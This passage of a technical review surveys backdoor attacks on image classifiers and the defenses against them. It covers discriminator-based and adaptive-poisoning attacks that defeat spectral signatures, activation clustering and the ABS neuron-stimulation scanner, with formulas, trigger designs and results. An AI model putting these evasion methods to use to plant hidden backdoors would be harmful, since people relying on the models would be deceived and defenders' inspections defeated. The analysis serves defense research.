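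Here $z(x)$ is the representation of input $x$, the activations of all neurons in the chosen layer. The left-hand term is the usual classification loss on clean and triggered pictures, with the attacker's label on the triggered ones. $\mathcal{L}_{rep}$ is the mean squared difference between the layer's activations and the desired ones, $t(x)$. The desired activation $t_n(x)$ of neuron $n$ is its old activation times $s_n$, which is a small number $k$ for the suspect neurons and 1 for all others. Tan and Shokri weighted the two terms equally ($\lambda = 1$) and trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data.

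Suppose a suspect neuron averages 1 on clean inputs and 9 on triggered ones. The defender would prune it first because of this gap of 8. Multiplying its activations by $k = 0.00001$ reduces the averages to 0.00001 and 0.00009, and the gap to 0.00008. A harmless neuron whose average drifts from 1.3 to 1.2 when the trigger appears has a gap of 0.1, which is more than a thousand times larger, so the defender now prunes the harmless neuron first.

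In the DenseNet trained on GTSRB, the defender's pruning removed clean neurons before backdoor neurons. Accuracy fell steeply and the attack success rate (ASR) rose. Tan and Shokri attribute the rise to the backdoor signal growing in relative size as the clean neurons around it disappear.

Recovering a signal this small requires enormous weights in the next layer, where a weight of 0.5 would have to become 50,000. A defender who inspects weights instead of activations should easily spot a weight that large. Training for 30 epochs also seems unlikely to produce one.

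The network may be able to satisfy the squared penalty more simply, by switching off the suspect neurons and sending the trigger signal through others, as long as it changes those only slightly. The penalty barely distinguishes a silent neuron from one that carries an accurate, scaled-down copy of the old signal. In the example, silence on triggered inputs adds an error of about 0.000000008. Tan and Shokri intended the signal to keep its old path at a smaller scale, but they did not measure which of the two happened. The difference matters to a defender because only the scaled version leaves enormous weights behind.

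### Training against a discriminator

The scaling attack works against one known rule. For the general version, Tan and Shokri divide the network into two parts. $H$ is everything up to the chosen layer and outputs the representation $H(x)$. $C$ is everything after it and turns the representation into a class. They add a third network, the discriminator $D$, which receives $H(x)$ and estimates the probability that $x$ carries the trigger. With $B(x) = 1$ for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones, the discriminator trains to lower

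$$\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)), B(x)\big) = -B(x)\log D(H(x)) - \big(1-B(x)\big)\log\big(1-D(H(x))\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when $D$ gives high probabilities to triggered inputs and low ones to clean inputs. The classifier trains at the same time to lower

$$\mathcal{L}\big(C(H(x)), y\big) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)), B(x)\big)$$

Because of the minus sign, raising the discriminator's loss lowers the classifier's, so $H$ learns representations from which $D$ cannot pick out the triggered inputs. $\lambda$ sets how much classification performance the attacker will give up for this. Tan and Shokri used values between 10 and 50, far above the 1 used in the targeted attack. Their discriminator has three fully connected layers, and they added random noise to its inputs early in training. Both losses settled to constant values.

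The attacker's aim is $p_c \approx p_b$, where $p_c$ and $p_b$ are the distributions of clean and triggered representations. Taken literally, this aim conflicts with the backdoor. $C$ sees only the representation, so if the two distributions were identical, $C$ would assign triggered inputs to the target class exactly as often as it assigns clean inputs there. In a ten-class problem that is about 10% of the time. More generally, if $a$ is the share of clean inputs that the network puts in the target class, then

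$$d_{TV}(p_c, p_b) \;\ge\; \text{ASR} - a$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With an ASR of 95% on CIFAR-10, the distance is at least 0.85.

An attacker can make triggered inputs resemble clean inputs of the target class, but not clean inputs of all classes. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a family of attacks in which triggered inputs collapse into the target class's region of the representation space. A defense that examines one predicted class at a time may then detect no difference between triggered and clean inputs. A defense that compares triggered inputs with clean inputs of all classes, as the gap rule does, still has a difference to detect, because the neurons that mark the target class also respond to the trigger.

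*When the World Lies* (2026) reports a related conflict in world models, networks that predict how an environment responds to actions so that a planner can choose among them. When the trigger was too faint for the encoder to separate triggered from clean observations, the attack still hijacked 95% of the steps, but the model no longer reliably kept its performance on clean inputs. The overlap came from the faint trigger, not a penalty, but the constraint on the later layers is the same.

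### Tests against two dataset filters

Two of the defenses that Tan and Shokri tested clean up a training set instead of a network. Both start from a network trained on the suspect data, collect its representations of all pictures with a given label, and look for a subgroup among them. The defender then removes the pictures in that subgroup and trains a new network on the rest.

Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Madry, finds the direction along which the representations of one class vary most. A large group of poisoned pictures tends to create that direction, so the method gives a high outlier score to pictures that lie far along it. In these tests the defender removed 1.5 times as many pictures as the attacker had poisoned, starting with the highest scores. The method works when the average representations of clean and poisoned pictures are far enough apart.

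Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, reduces each representation in a class to 10 to 15 numbers and splits the class into two clusters. It returns two clusters even when no pictures are poisoned, so to decide whether a cluster is poisoned, the defender trains a new network without that cluster and checks how the network classifies the pictures left out. Tan and Shokri skipped this step and assumed that the defender always discards the cluster with more poison, which favors the defense. They scored the split with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect separation of clean and poisoned pictures and about 0 for a random split.

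Each table cell lists the number for the ordinary backdoor first, then the number for the network trained against a discriminator. ASR (attack success rate) is measured on the new network after the defender has filtered the data.

| Network | Poisoned pictures left by spectral signatures | ASR afterwards | Rand index of the clusters | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% / 63.0% | 1.1% / 97.3% | 0.979 / 0.182 | 1.7% / 76.4% |
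| DenseNet, GTSRB | 1.5% / 68.5% | 0.0% / 89.9% | 0.997 / 0.271 | 0.0% / 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% / 46.9% | 1.5% / 97.3% | 0.998 / 0.001 | 1.9% / 96.2% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.6% / 54.4% | 0.3% / 90.3% | 0.997 / 0.642 | 1.1% / 74.3% |

Both filters work almost perfectly on the ordinary backdoor and fail on the other one. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures did about as well as removing pictures at random. Poisoned pictures made up 31% of the target class and the defender removed 46.5% of the class, so random removal would have left 53.5% of the poisoned pictures. Spectral signatures left 63.0% in one network and 46.9% in the other. On GTSRB, random removal would have left only 31%, but spectral signatures left 68.5% and 54.4%, so the filter removed clean pictures at a higher rate than poisoned ones. For the DenseNet, the figures imply that the filter removed nearly every clean picture of the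 target class, which a defender would notice when testing the retrained network on clean signs.

Triggered and clean inputs matched less completely in the VGG trained on GTSRB, where a Rand index of 0.642 indicates a fairly good split between them, but ASR stayed at 74.3%. A filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned samples to be useful, because a small number left behind can teach the backdoor again. Tan and Shokri cite earlier work in which about 50 poisoned samples gave an ASR above 90%.

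These tests assume a defender who uses representations from the attacker's network to clean the attacker's data, then trains a new network on it. This is an odd assumption, because a defender who has the data and is willing to train could also train the network used for inspection. That training would not involve the discriminator, so the poisoned pictures would separate from the clean ones as they did for the ordinary backdoor. The attack therefore protects poisoned data only when the defender inspects it with the attacker's network.

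### Longer training, and an outside test

Pruning was harder to evade than the filters. Thirty epochs of training against the discriminator were enough to evade the filters, but Tan and Shokri needed 1,000 to resist pruning, ten times as many as they used to train the original network. They report a pruning test of this version only for the VGG network on CIFAR-10. By the time the defender had completely removed the backdoor, accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. The targeted version resisted the same pruning rule better. Tan and Shokri do not say why resisting pruning took so much more training, but a plausible reason is that the gap rule uses clean inputs of every class for its comparison.

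They also give no clean accuracy for the finished networks before any defense, so their paper doesn't show how much the attack reduces accuracy on the normal task. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this in *TrojanZoo*, an independent benchmark. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks per attack on CIFAR-10. One of the attacks, which they call adversarial backdoor embedding, matches Tan and Shokri's discriminator method in its description. Its clean accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 95.3% for BadNets and 95.4% for a network without a backdoor. Its ASR was 95.3%, compared with 93.3% for BadNets. The attack therefore reduces clean accuracy only slightly, at least on an easy dataset.

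The benefit against neuron-level defenses was also small or negative. Fine-Pruning lowered the discriminator attack's ASR by 84.5 points, to about 11%, and raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points. BadNets' ASR fell by 82.9 points, to about 10%. ABS, which varies one neuron at a time and watches the output, flagged the discriminator attack more strongly than BadNets, with average anomaly scores of 8.45 and 3.02 respectively. Scores above 2 count as suspicious. The discriminator attack's scores varied a good deal between networks, with a standard deviation of 3.22.

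Pang and colleagues also measured how much clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons. They listed the most active neurons in the next-to-last layer for each kind of input, then computed one minus the ratio of shared neurons to all neurons on either list. The result was 0.03 for a clean network, 0.59 for BadNets and 0.54 for the discriminator attack. This means that about 58% of the neurons on one list were also on the other for BadNets, and about 63% for the discriminator attack, a modest gain for an attack built to make the two kinds of input indistinguishable. However, Pang and colleagues used the same setup for all attacks, and an attacker who trained for 1,000 epochs might have done better.

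### Why a match in one layer does not prove spreading

A backdoor whose activations resemble clean ones can still depend on a single neuron, because a match in the values that neurons take is little evidence of how many of them matter. For example, one neuron in a layer of 512 might output 5 for clean pictures of airplanes and about 0 for everything else. An attacker whose target class is "airplane" trains the network so that the trigger also raises this neuron to 5 and makes the rest of the layer's activations match those of clean airplanes. Triggered pictures and clean airplanes now have the same distribution in this layer, so a filter that examines the airplane class finds a single group. But that one neuron alone determines whether the network outputs "airplane", and raising it by hand would change any picture's class. The high ABS scores in Pang and colleagues' benchmark are consistent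 with something like this.

The pruning result on VGG is ambiguous for the same reason. When a backdoor lasts until accuracy falls to 20%, the curve looks the same whether the backdoor depends on a few neurons that rank low under the gap rule, perhaps because the normal task activates them just as strongly, or depends a little on very many neurons.

Distribution matching does not make the trigger-activated change (TAC) small. TAC compares each picture with the same picture plus the trigger. A triggered ship that ends up among the airplanes has moved far from where the clean ship was, even if nothing distinguishes it from the airplanes. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses this displacement to defend networks already in use. It estimates the direction in which the trigger shifts representations, from pairs of clean and triggered pictures or from a reconstructed trigger, and assumes that the shift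 is about the same for every picture. Matching does not rule out such a shared shift. The defense's weakness is that the defender needs a trigger or a stand-in, such as the shift that image corruptions cause.

An attack that uses a discriminator can also leave differences in the layers the discriminator does not cover. *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (2021) measured the distance between clean and triggered representations at three depths of ordinary backdoored networks, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. In a ResNet-18, the distance was 0.27 at the first depth, 1.26 at the second and 3.61 at the third. Samples of the same class differed by only 0.02 at every depth, and samples of different classes by 0.08, 0.40 and 1.18. At all three depths, triggered inputs were about three times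 as far from clean ones as the classes were from each other. An attacker who matches only the last layer can therefore leave neurons that detect the trigger in earlier layers, where a defender can prune them. The paper addresses this by penalizing the distance at several depths at once.

*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that alters only the output layer of a clean, trusted network, as if for harmless fine-tuning. In the next-to-last layer, clean pictures form one cluster per class, with sparsely occupied space between the clusters. The attacker retrains the output layer so that the target class's region extends into this space, then makes pictures whose representations fall there. The attacked network had 95% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10, and 65% and 94% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

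Pruning the hidden layers of such a network should accomplish little, since honest training produced every neuron in them. Zhang and colleagues state that their triggered pictures also resemble clean ones in the representation space. But by construction the triggered pictures fall between the clusters, where few clean pictures do, so a defender who obtained some of them might detect them by their position. The attack also illustrates that a hidden layer's activations may have little to do with where a backdoor is located. Defenses that do not compare clean with triggered activations avoid the attacks in this section more directly. One is Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which, according to *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies* (2021), brings out backdoor behavior by perturbing neurons without any trigger.

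### Reducing separation by poisoning alone

Tan and Shokri's attack requires control of the training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether an attacker who can only add pictures to the training data could achieve something similar. Here the victim trains an ordinary network from scratch, so the attacker cannot use a discriminator.

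They offer two explanations of why poisoned pictures usually form a cluster of their own. The network may learn an excessively strong signal for the trigger, since that signal has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Or it may learn the trigger as a separate shortcut, unrelated to the features it uses for the normal task. Their attack counters both by adding training pictures, called regularization samples, that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network can then no longer fit the data by predicting the target class whenever it detects the trigger, and has to combine the trigger with other features of the picture.

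Such samples also weaken the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues use a weaker trigger during training than at test time. In the blended version, the trigger is a faint second image that the attacker cuts into 16 pieces. Each poisoned training picture gets a random half of the pieces at 15% opacity, and test pictures get all 16 at 20%. In the patch version, a training picture gets one of four patches, mostly translucent, and a test picture gets two of them at full opacity. The variety of partial triggers also scatters the poisoned pictures in the representation space.

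The attacker adds 150 pictures with the target label, about 0.3% of CIFAR-10's training set, plus 150 regularization samples for the blended version or 300 for the patch version. Qi and colleagues tested spectral signatures, activation clustering, and SPECTRE, a filter built on robust statistics that was the strongest of its kind in their experiments. The table gives averages over three ResNet-20 networks. A lower silhouette score means weaker separation between the clean and poisoned clusters.

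| Attack | ASR, no defense | Silhouette score | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Poison removed by clustering | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Adaptive blend | 76.5% | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

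Clean accuracy was 91.5% and 91.6% for the adaptive attacks, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on clean data. The blended version mainly loses ASR, and it loses more as the number of regularization samples increases. With no regularization samples, ASR was 89.0% and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. With 150, ASR was 76.5% and SPECTRE removed 6.9%, and with 450, ASR was 56.5% and SPECTRE removed none. The weaker training trigger is also necessary, since ASR dropped to 52.1% without it.

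The rows for ordinary attacks qualify Tan and Shokri's results. Both filters appeared to work almost perfectly in the 2019 experiments, which used 5% poison and an opaque white square. With a faint trigger and 150 poisoned pictures, they fail even against attackers who make no attempt to evade detection. Activation clustering found none of the Blend poison, and spectral signatures found about half. SPECTRE is therefore the more meaningful comparison, but on GTSRB it also removed none of the ordinary Blend poison, so results there show little about what the adaptive attacks add.

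The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned pictures instead of 150, because the network again learned a strong signal for the trigger. On VGG-16, spectral signatures removed between 53% and 60% of the poison. Qi and colleagues also used the true labels to fit a linear boundary between clean and poisoned representations, and found that the two groups still differ, though much less than before. They write that attackers who control training, including Tan and Shokri, have made the groups completely indistinguishable. The Rand index of 0.642 in one of Tan and Shokri's own networks suggests that this overstates their success.

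Reducing the separation did not reliably help the attacks against other kinds of defense. Fine-Pruning left the adaptive blended attack at an ASR of 77.5% and the adaptive patch attack at 99.5%, while accuracy fell to between 76% and 81%. But it also left ordinary Blend at 78.1% and ordinary BadNets at 88.9%, so most of that resistance existed before adaptation. Neural Cleanse, which in this test used the reconstructed trigger for retraining instead of pruning, reduced the adaptive patch attack to 2.2% but the adaptive blended one only to 72.4%. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the network using a fine-tuned copy as a guide, reduced the blended attack to 9.5% and the patch attack to 19.5%, but left clean accuracy at about 81%, roughly ten points below where the networks had started.

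## Neuron stimulation and training penalties that spread the response

Tan and Shokri's attacks make triggered inputs resemble clean ones inside the network, which helps against a defender who compares the two. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), the scanner of Liu, Lee and colleagues, instead sets each neuron's activation directly, so it can find a neuron that produces the target class even if none of the defender's images activates it. To evade ABS, an attacker has to train a network in which no single neuron has that much influence. Liu, Lee and colleagues tried to train such networks using three penalties meant to spread the trigger response, and ABS still detected every one. But their experiment was small, and ABS did worse in later tests by other teams.

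### How a scan works

The defender needs the trained network and at least one clean picture per class. For each picture $x$ and neuron $n$, the scan gives one curve per class, $Z_t(a; n, x)$, which shows how the output for class $t$ changes as the defender varies the activation $a$ of $n$ and holds the other neurons in its layer fixed.

In a ReLU network these curves consist of straight segments, and an exact method can find every point where two segments meet. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the exact method took hours on a ResNet, so ABS samples the curves instead. It starts at the activation that the clean picture produces and moves up and down from there, adding samples wherever three neighboring points do not lie on a line. It stops moving up once the curves of all classes keep a constant slope. The sampling points differ between classes,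 so a narrow peak that falls between two samples of one curve will probably show up in the samples of another, and ABS will then add samples there.

ABS then ranks the neurons:

$$e_t(n) = \min_{x:\,y(x)\neq t}\Big[\max_a Z_t(a;n,x) - Z_t(x)\Big], \qquad \text{score}(n) = e_{(1)}(n) - e_{(2)}(n)$$

Here $Z_t(x)$ is the output for class $t$ on image $x$ without stimulation. Stimulating neuron $n$ can raise this output by some maximum amount on each image, and $e_t(n)$ is the smallest of these maximum rises. The neuron's score is its largest $e_t(n)$ across classes minus its second largest.

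Suppose neuron A raises "car" by 9, 7 and 8 on three pictures and no other class by more than 1. Its score is at least 6. Neuron B raises "car" by 11 and 10 on two pictures but only by 2 on the third, so its score is at most 2. Taking the minimum over the pictures removes neurons like B, because a trigger has to work on every picture while an ordinary feature often helps a class on only some. Neuron C raises "airplane" by 9 and "horse" by 8, so it scores 1. Subtracting the second-best class removes neurons like C, which represent something that several classes share.

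A high score does not prove that an input can raise the neuron's activation that far. So for each of the ten top-ranked neurons, the defender searches for a patch that raises the neuron's activation, leaves the other neurons in the layer unchanged, and covers little of the picture (at most 6% in most of the experiments). This usually fails for an ordinary neuron, because any input feature that raises its activation also changes the activations of its neighbors. In a digit network, a benign and a compromised neuron had similar curves, but no input raised the benign one above 1.8, while a triggered input raised the compromised one to 10.4.

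The defender builds the patch using 30% of the clean pictures and tests it on the rest. The attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger, or REASR, is the share of these test pictures that the network assigns to the target class when the patch is added.

### What the scan found in ordinary backdoored networks

Liu, Lee and colleagues scanned 177 backdoored and 144 benign networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They downloaded seven of the backdoored networks and trained the other 170, using five kinds of patch, two faint perturbations and two photo filters as triggers. REASR was at least 90% for every reported combination of network and trigger, except for one traffic-sign detector at 77%.

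Benign networks scored lower, but not always by much. The highest REASR among benign CIFAR-10 networks was 80%, reached in two of the four architectures. Two of the 20 benign VGG networks scored that high, and most scored below 65%. The patches behind these scores looked like deer antlers, which most deer in CIFAR-10 have, so the network had learned a real feature of deer that works much like a trigger.

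The paper gives these raw scores instead of a verdict for each network, because verdicts depend on the settings, so its comparison with Neural Cleanse is uneven. For VGG on CIFAR-10 with patch and perturbation triggers, it lists a detection accuracy of 98% for ABS, 27% for Neural Cleanse with one picture per class, and 60% for Neural Cleanse with the full training set. The ABS figure is an average REASR, while the Neural Cleanse figures are the shares of networks in which it found the right target class. ABS probably still detects better, given the size of the gap.

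The scores are also coarse because, with one picture for each of ten classes, a single picture changes REASR by 10 points or more. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports that the released code flags a network when REASR exceeds 88%. At that cutoff, the traffic-sign detector with 77% would have passed as clean.

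Liu, Lee and colleagues also counted compromised neurons, defined as those whose patch scored within 5 points of the best patch among the ten candidates. The average per backdoored network ranged from 2.0 for VGG on ImageNet to 8.0 for a face recognizer, and from 3.1 to 5.3 on CIFAR-10. The count cannot exceed ten, and it measures how many neurons could each lead the defender to a working trigger, not how the network divides the trigger response among them.

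*FaceHack* (2020) describes backdoors triggered by facial characteristics. It reports that several neurons in the next-to-last layer fire strongly for its trigger, and argues partly from this that ABS would fail. But backdoored networks normally have several strongly responding neurons, including the networks that ABS caught.

### Why one neuron has to be enough

Besides assuming that one neuron is enough, ABS assumes that the trigger sends almost any picture to the target class. Both assumptions held in all the networks that Liu, Lee and colleagues studied, but they expected that more advanced attacks might violate these assumptions. ABS also needs a fixed list of output classes to watch. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language-model agents, points out that this requirement does not fit a model whose trigger depends on context and leads to an action that the model generates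 step by step.

A simple additive model shows how far stimulation still reaches when several neurons share the trigger response. Suppose the target output must rise by 12 for the target class to win, and $m$ neurons each rise by $d$ when the trigger appears. If all have the same weight $w$ to the output, then $w = 12/(md)$ and each contributes $12/m$. A defender who sets one of them to its triggered value sees only that part. A defender who raises it by a larger amount $r$ sees

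$$\frac{12\,r}{m\,d}$$

which reaches 12 when $r \ge md$. The table assumes $d = 5$.

| Neurons sharing the response ($m$) | Output rise when one neuron takes its triggered value | How far one neuron must rise to add 12 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 12 | 1 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 500 |

If activations in this layer normally stay below 20, a defender who keeps to that range can expose a backdoor that uses up to four neurons, and a defender who goes to three times that range can expose one that uses up to twelve. ABS goes beyond the normal range, so when a handful of neurons share a backdoor, several of them can still look compromised individually. That would be consistent with the counts of two to eight.

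The ranking can exclude backdoor neurons, even though the model suggests that stimulation always works if the defender pushes hard enough. With 100 backdoor neurons, each has a weight of 0.024, while an honest neuron for some feature of the target class might have a weight of 0.5. Raising each activation by 60 adds 1.44 to the output for the backdoor neuron and 30 for the honest one, so the backdoor neurons will not be among the ten candidates. In real networks, pushing a neuron far outside its usual range may also raise the outputs for other classes, which lowers the neuron's score.

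The patch search also works against the defender because it looks for an input that moves one neuron and leaves the others alone, while the true trigger moves all $m$. With twelve neurons, the true trigger raises the tested neuron by 5 and the other eleven by a total of 55, so it scores poorly in the search.

### Three penalties against concentration

Liu, Lee and colleagues considered an attacker who controls training and adds a penalty to the classification loss. They tried three. With $z_k$ for the activation of neuron $k$ in a layer of $K$ neurons, $\bar z$ for the layer's mean and $\delta(x)$ for the picture with the trigger, they amount to

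$$P_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k (z_k-\bar z)^2}, \quad P_{\text{mean}} = \tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k \big(z_k(\delta(x))-z_k(x)\big)^2, \quad P_{\text{max}} = \max_k \big(z_k(\delta(x))-z_k(x)\big)^2$$

The standard-deviation penalty pushes all neurons in the layer toward similar activations, so that no neuron stands out. Unlike Tan and Shokri's discriminator, the other two penalties act directly on the trigger-activated change (TAC), which is the change in a neuron's activation that the trigger causes. One penalizes the average TAC, and the other penalizes the largest.

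In the additive model, the mean squared penalty rewards spreading. Suppose every neuron has a weight of 1 to the output. A single neuron that supplies the full 12 adds $12^2 = 144$ to the sum of squares, twelve neurons that supply 1 each add 12 in total, and a hundred that supply 0.12 each add 1.44. But training can also reach 1.44 with a single neuron by giving it a weight of 10 to the output, so that it needs to change by only 1.2. A low penalty therefore does not show that many neurons take part.

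Liu, Lee and colleagues tested the penalties on CIFAR-10 with NiN, VGG and ResNet110, varying the weight of each penalty to get a series of networks. ASR was 100% in all of them. Clean accuracy usually fell as the penalty's value fell, and they stopped when accuracy had dropped by more than 3% or when the penalty was close to zero, as happened with the maximum penalty on NiN and ResNet110. ABS detected every network, but only after they let it build patches for 40 candidate neurons instead of 10. The penalties had apparently pushed the compromised neurons down the ranking without removing them.

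A three percent accuracy loss is large compared with that of ordinary backdoors. On CIFAR-10, VGG networks with patch triggers lost at most 1.8 points and sometimes gained a little. The true loss may be larger, since the plots for the penalized VGG networks extend only to 86% or 88% accuracy, while benign VGG networks averaged 92.7%.

The amount of spreading also varied a good deal. According to the plots, the mean squared difference fell from 4.89 to 0.18 in NiN and from 38.99 to 5.21 in ResNet110, but only from 8.67 to 6.49 in VGG. The VGG result is therefore weak evidence about well-spread backdoors, because the attacker could not spread this one further without losing too much accuracy.

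If the maximum penalty keeps every neuron in a layer from changing by more than a tiny amount and the trigger still works every time, later weights must be amplifying these changes. For example, if a change of 0.1 in a neuron adds 12 to the output, the neuron's effective weight is 120, so raising it by 1 adds 120. ABS would find such a neuron more easily than an ordinary compromised one. This may be why ABS still worked, but Liu, Lee and colleagues did not examine the weights or count how many neurons took part in the trigger response.

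Checking 40 candidates instead of 10 also gives a benign network more chances to produce something like the antlers, because a network's REASR is the best score among its candidates. If each candidate in a benign network had an independent 2% chance of yielding a working patch, the chance of a false alarm would be 18% with 10 candidates and 55% with 40. The paper reports benign scores only for 10 candidates, so it does not measure this effect.

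The same people designed the defense and these attacks. None of the three penalties includes the quantity ABS uses to rank neurons, which is how much one output rises when one neuron's activation changes. Attackers who run an ABS-like search during training penalize that quantity directly.

### What other teams found

Qiu and colleagues reran the released ABS code on networks not designed to evade it. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with a small patch as the trigger, and poisoned 50%, 11% or 1.5% of the training images. The attack success rate was above 99% each time, but ABS detected the backdoor only when 50% of the images were poisoned. At 11% and 1.5%, REASR, the success rate of the trigger that ABS reconstructs, stayed below the 88% cutoff and was about the same as for a clean network.

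They suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in one or a few neurons, while lighter poisoning scatters it through the network. This is a guess, since they did not measure how many neurons were involved. It also conflicts with the original evaluation. Liu, Lee and colleagues poisoned 1%, 9% and 50% of the pictures and reported one score, usually 100%, for the three networks together. Qiu and colleagues could not tell whether that score was the best of the three.

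Part of the disagreement may come from the software. Yingqi Liu, the first author of the ABS paper, warns on the code page that the public version works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some architectures, so anyone who uses it on traffic signs has to adapt it. The need to adapt it would not explain the failures on CIFAR-10, though.

Qiu and colleagues then limited how far the weights could change. They trained a clean network and fine-tuned it on poisoned data. After each fine-tuning step, they moved any weight more than 0.01 from its clean value back within that limit. They poisoned half the pictures, the rate at which ABS had worked before.

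| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | ASR | REASR, clean network | REASR, backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.0% | 99.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.3% | 99.8% | 57.7% | 56.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 99.9% | 32.7% | 31.2% |

ABS could not distinguish the backdoored networks from the clean ones, and the attacker kept nearly all of the ASR. Spreading is a more plausible explanation here than in the poisoning experiment. If no weight or bias moves by more than 0.01, then for the same inputs $a_{\text{prev}}$ from the previous layer, a neuron's sum before ReLU changes by at most

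$$0.01\,\big(\lVert a_{\text{prev}}\rVert_1 + 1\big)$$

where $\lVert a_{\text{prev}}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of those inputs. If they add up to 200, the sum can shift by about 2. No neuron can acquire a strong new response in one step, so the trigger signal has to build up over many neurons and several layers. The bound does not exclude a neuron that already reacted strongly to such patches in the clean network, and Qiu and colleagues did not count neurons in this case either.

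Unusual triggers provide further evidence against the one-neuron assumption. Veldanda and Garg trained a CIFAR-10 network to respond only when a picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square, and ABS missed it. This was their only test of ABS, because the program they had supported only one dataset and one architecture. Liu, Lee and colleagues had already excluded triggers that need combinations from the scope of ABS. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 survey, goes further and states that a trigger spread across the picture easily bypasses ABS. But spreading a trigger over the input does not by itself spread the response over neurons. In the original evaluation, ABS reached a REASR of 100% for a trigger in several pieces on all eight combinations of dataset and architecture.

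Two attack papers report success against ABS but explain less about why. *SGBA* (2021) let ABS scan almost all neurons with a large set of pictures, but ABS still could not separate the attack's networks from benign ones on CIFAR-10. Checking more candidates was enough against the three penalties but did not help there. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used ABS to find compromised neurons and switched them off, but ASR stayed between 93.9% and 99.0% on six datasets. The paper attributes this to its faint triggers, which it says change the distribution of activations instead of driving a few neurons to abnormal values. However, switching neurons off tests whether ABS found the right ones, and a defender might still have flagged the network.

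### The cost of stimulating groups

A defender can look for a shared backdoor by stimulating several neurons at once, but a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and 22,238,720 triples. If testing the 512 channels singly took one minute, testing all pairs would take more than four hours and all triples 30 days. These times assume that a group needs no more stimulation levels than a single neuron. If the defender tries 20 levels for each neuron in a group, a pair needs 400 tests and a triple 8,000, which raises the totals to about three and a half days and 33 years. No such search is feasible for a backdoor that uses 50 neurons. Testing neurons singly is already slow in a large network, and the stimulation step alone took Liu, Lee and colleagues five hours on a face recognizer with 145 million weights.

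If the neurons contribute independently, as in the additive model, a defender can avoid enumerating combinations of them. One backward pass through the network gives the weight of every neuron on the target output. Raising all 100 backdoor neurons by 5 then adds the full 12 to that output, although each neuron adds little alone. However, many benign neurons raised together can also push a picture into almost any class, so the defender still has to show that an input can produce the combination.

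Neurons that interact are harder to find by testing them one at a time. Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0,\,u+v-8)$, and the trigger raises both $u$ and $v$ from 0 to 5. The output is 2 when both are 5, but 0 when one is 5 and the other is 0. Raising $u$ alone to 10 also gives 2. Testing each neuron alone therefore fails within the normal range but may work beyond it.

Liu, Lee and colleagues tried stimulating several neurons together in an appendix experiment. They repeated the patch search on 15 NiN networks with patch triggers, this time maximizing the summed activation of all the compromised neurons that ABS found in each network. The resulting patches looked no better than those built from one neuron, and both kinds had a very high REASR. Liu, Lee and colleagues took this as support for using one neuron. But each of these neurons had already passed the single-neuron test, so the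 experiment shows that joint stimulation is possible, but not that it can find a backdoor that single stimulation misses. They describe choosing which neurons to combine as the open problem.

Yingqi Liu later made ABS less dependent on a single neuron in a version for TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition. According to the code page, its patch search also rewards a higher output for the target class, not just a higher activation of the suspect neuron. A patch can therefore score well by changing the activations of many neurons, as a shared backdoor requires, although the defender still stimulates neurons one at a time to choose where to start the search.

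### Scanners that let an optimizer choose the group

Later methods mostly replace the list of combinations with an optimization over all neurons of a layer, or of the whole network. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) starts from any picture, even random noise, and alters it to maximize a weighted sum of all neuron activations. It optimizes the weights along with the picture, so the defender doesn't have to guess which neurons matter. The defender then checks how much the altered picture changes the network's outputs.

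Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, search for a group directly. They split the network at the last convolutional layer, write $a$ for the activations there on a clean picture and $\mathcal{B}$ for the rest of the network, and solve

$$\min_{F,\,m}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathcal{B}\big((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t\big),\, y_t\Big)$$

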